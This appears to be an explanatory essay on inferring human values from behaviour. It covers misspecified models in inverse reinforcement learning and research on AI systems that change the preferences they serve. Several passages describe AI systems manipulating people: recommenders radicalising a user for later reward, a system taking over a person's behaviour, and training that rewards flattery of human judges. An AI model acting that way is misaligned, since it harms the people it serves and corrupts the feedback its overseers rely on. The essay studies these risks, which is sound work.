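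Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold. If she calls, she may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

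The steps of her reasoning would show us whether she was calculating odds or watching Bob, but only if we knew what each step stood for, and the steps aren't labelled in her brain. Observing what she does when she knows Bob's hand would be easier. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but add that we rely on many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behaviour.

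We could also ask people what they value. Asking "Which poster would you hang if nobody ever visited?" would probably settle the poster example. In the formal argument, an answer is one more action, so a planner that reverses everything else can reverse the answer too. Few people would worry about that possibility. A more practical objection is that answers change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their values.

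Still, assuming that people's considered answers are usually informative is much weaker than assuming that everything they buy is good for them. The theorem shows that a machine can't learn values from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but it doesn't show that the missing assumptions have to be elaborate.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be somewhat wrong, so engineers need to know how much damage a small error does. Most of the research concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from a series of actions. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, extends the logit rule for choosing between posters:

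P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes every later reward, assuming the person acts as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A higher β means the person chooses more carefully.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct bias and once assuming Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who doesn't know she is short-sighted assumes she can see both, and wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

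Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as assumed but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. They construct this person by changing her behaviour at precisely the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

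They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c comes from an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

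Their simulations support the encouraging result. In one, a person crosses a grid towards a goal of unknown value and can settle for a smaller reward on the way. Thirty per cent of her moves go in the wrong direction. When the simulated people underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future, the error in the inferred value grew with the error in the model, without sudden jumps.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The observer had to infer from how they flew where the pad was. The estimate improved as the assumed player became more like the real ones.

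That test was fairly easy because the observer had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the players' actual behaviour. An engineer who doesn't know how people actually behave can't improve her model this way. She might account for one bias but miss another that had been cancelling it out.

### Which errors matter most?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual models can tolerate with unlimited data. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. A Boltzmann-rational model still identifies the best course of action for anyone who takes the best action most often in each situation and every other action at least occasionally. But if we need the correct ranking of all courses of action, it tolerates only a wrong β.

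β sets the assumed level of choice noise. With unlimited choices and no ratings, a wrong β scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor without changing their order.

Errors about the discount rate, or about what people's actions lead to, are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct goal, however small the error. In 2022, they had expected that the goal would be nearly correct in such cases.

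Suppose a woman can walk home through the park or across the square. The routes are equally long, and she takes each half the time. An analyst who believes her discount rate is 0.91 concludes that the routes are worth the same to her. But the analyst can't tell from her choices whether the park has no effect on her or whether she gains 910 points on entering it and loses 1,000 one step later on leaving. Both possibilities give the route the same value, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0.

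Suppose her discount rate is really 0.90. The second reward function then makes the park worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 points, although she doesn't care which way she goes. If the two figures were a thousand times larger, the error would be 10,000 points. The analyst can't tell from her choices how large the figures are, because they always cancel out under the assumed discount rate.

Skalse and Abate measure errors as the distance between two reward functions, from 0 if they rank all courses of action identically to 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. For any error in the discount rate, they can find cases where this distance is almost 0.5 or more. If the error is in the observed behaviour, they can find cases where it is close to 1.

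The second result is less serious than it sounds. Under the logit rule with s = 1, someone who values the Monet a hundredth of a point more than the Kandinsky takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values it a hundredth less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. Confusing the two cases counts as a complete reversal on Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores how strong a preference is, but either person would lose only a hundredth of a point by getting the wrong painting.

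The park example is also less of a problem if we ignore huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

They criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between rewards in a way that can make two opposite goals look close together, and for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. That assumption explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown is the position of the landing pad, so a small error in the model of the player can distort the inferred goal in only a few ways. If the reward function can be almost anything, many goals fit the same behaviour, and a small error can favour one very different from the true goal. Human values are closer to this second case, so the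 success with Lunar Lander is weak evidence that engineers can safely infer values from a roughly correct model of people.

### When the system changes what people want

AI systems now give people recommendations, advice and arguments, which can change what they want. Their preferences may therefore depend on the machine that infers them. An analyst who assumes fixed preferences will mistake the results of this influence for what people wanted all along.

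Suppose many people rate the two posters equally, and an assistant then promotes the Monet, which raises everyone's liking for it by half a point. In the bell-curve model, with the usual noise levels, 69 per cent now choose the Monet. For each of them, an analyst who ignores the promotion estimates that they previously preferred the Monet by 0.40 points, when the correct estimate is 0.25. Across everyone, the analyst's average estimate is 0.15 in favour of the Monet, although the true average was zero. More choices from each person increase this error, because they measure the new preference more accurately. The average estimate rises towards the full half a point, and the analyst detects no influence from the promotion.

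The opposite policy treats every departure from the first ratings as a change in preference, so the analyst learns nothing about old preferences from choices. If the assistant had no influence, someone who chose the Monet after a tie in the first ratings would have a 75 per cent chance of having preferred it from the start, but this analyst would still put the chance at 50 per cent. An assistant using that estimate to respect her original taste could only choose at random.

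As with recommender systems, randomizing the promotions would show their average influence on choices, but not which of one person's choices they caused or whether she should mind being influenced.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In their model, a machine that tries to maximize the reward of a person who is not fully rational can always increase that reward by taking over her behaviour, if only to make her pursue her own goals more efficiently. They acknowledge that the model leaves out self-determination.

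### Which preference should count?

Even perfect knowledge of how someone's preferences will change doesn't determine which of them a machine should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can alter.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and values it at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100 points. If the system adds up his satisfaction at each moment, exposing him raises the total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

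Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points for every step of his new life.

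They compare eight answers in all:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The preference at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| The final preference | Objections people had before they changed don't count |
| The initial preference | It can prevent people from changing their minds, or make them miserable |
| The preferences people would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them improve on those, and can still influence them badly |
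| The preference at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often the only permitted option is to do nothing |
| The current preference, one step ahead | It is less capable, and may still choose clickbait |
| One preference singled out as correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| Every possible preference, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing | Often the only permitted option is to do nothing |

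Carroll and colleagues see the final preference as close to what engineers use when they train language models on people's judgements of finished responses. If a response persuades or flatters the person judging it, the training rewards that too.

A system that looks only one step ahead won't pursue changes whose benefits come later, such as Bob's conversion, but it also misses delayed harms. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more clicks immediately and then makes people distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans further ahead avoids it. No single planning horizon removes every reason to influence people.

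One attractive way to single out the correct preference is to choose the considered one, meaning what someone would want if she were better informed and had thought it through. This would probably rule out Bob's conversion. But nobody has made choices from that state of mind, so a machine has to infer the considered preference using assumptions about which of a person's present choices are mistakes, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. People may also never be able to reach the state of mind in which they would have the preferences the machine is trying to satisfy.

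The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which allows influence only if every version of the person would accept the result. In Bob's case, any exposure to conspiracy theories fails this test, which seems right. But Bob's example has the same mathematical structure as others in which the influence seems desirable, and the rule forbids that influence too.

These examples are very simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every reward function and how each action changes it. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because when friends' wishes change, people manage to help them without first agreeing on a theory of which wishes count.

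People can also say in advance which changes in their preferences they would accept. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant has evidence of two conflicting preferences about food and of a third preference about which should take priority. Their model can't express this third preference directly because its reward functions score actions, not changes from one preference to another, so they suggest adding scores for such changes. This would help with Alice's first request for fast food, but not if she had sincerely changed her mind about the rule as well.
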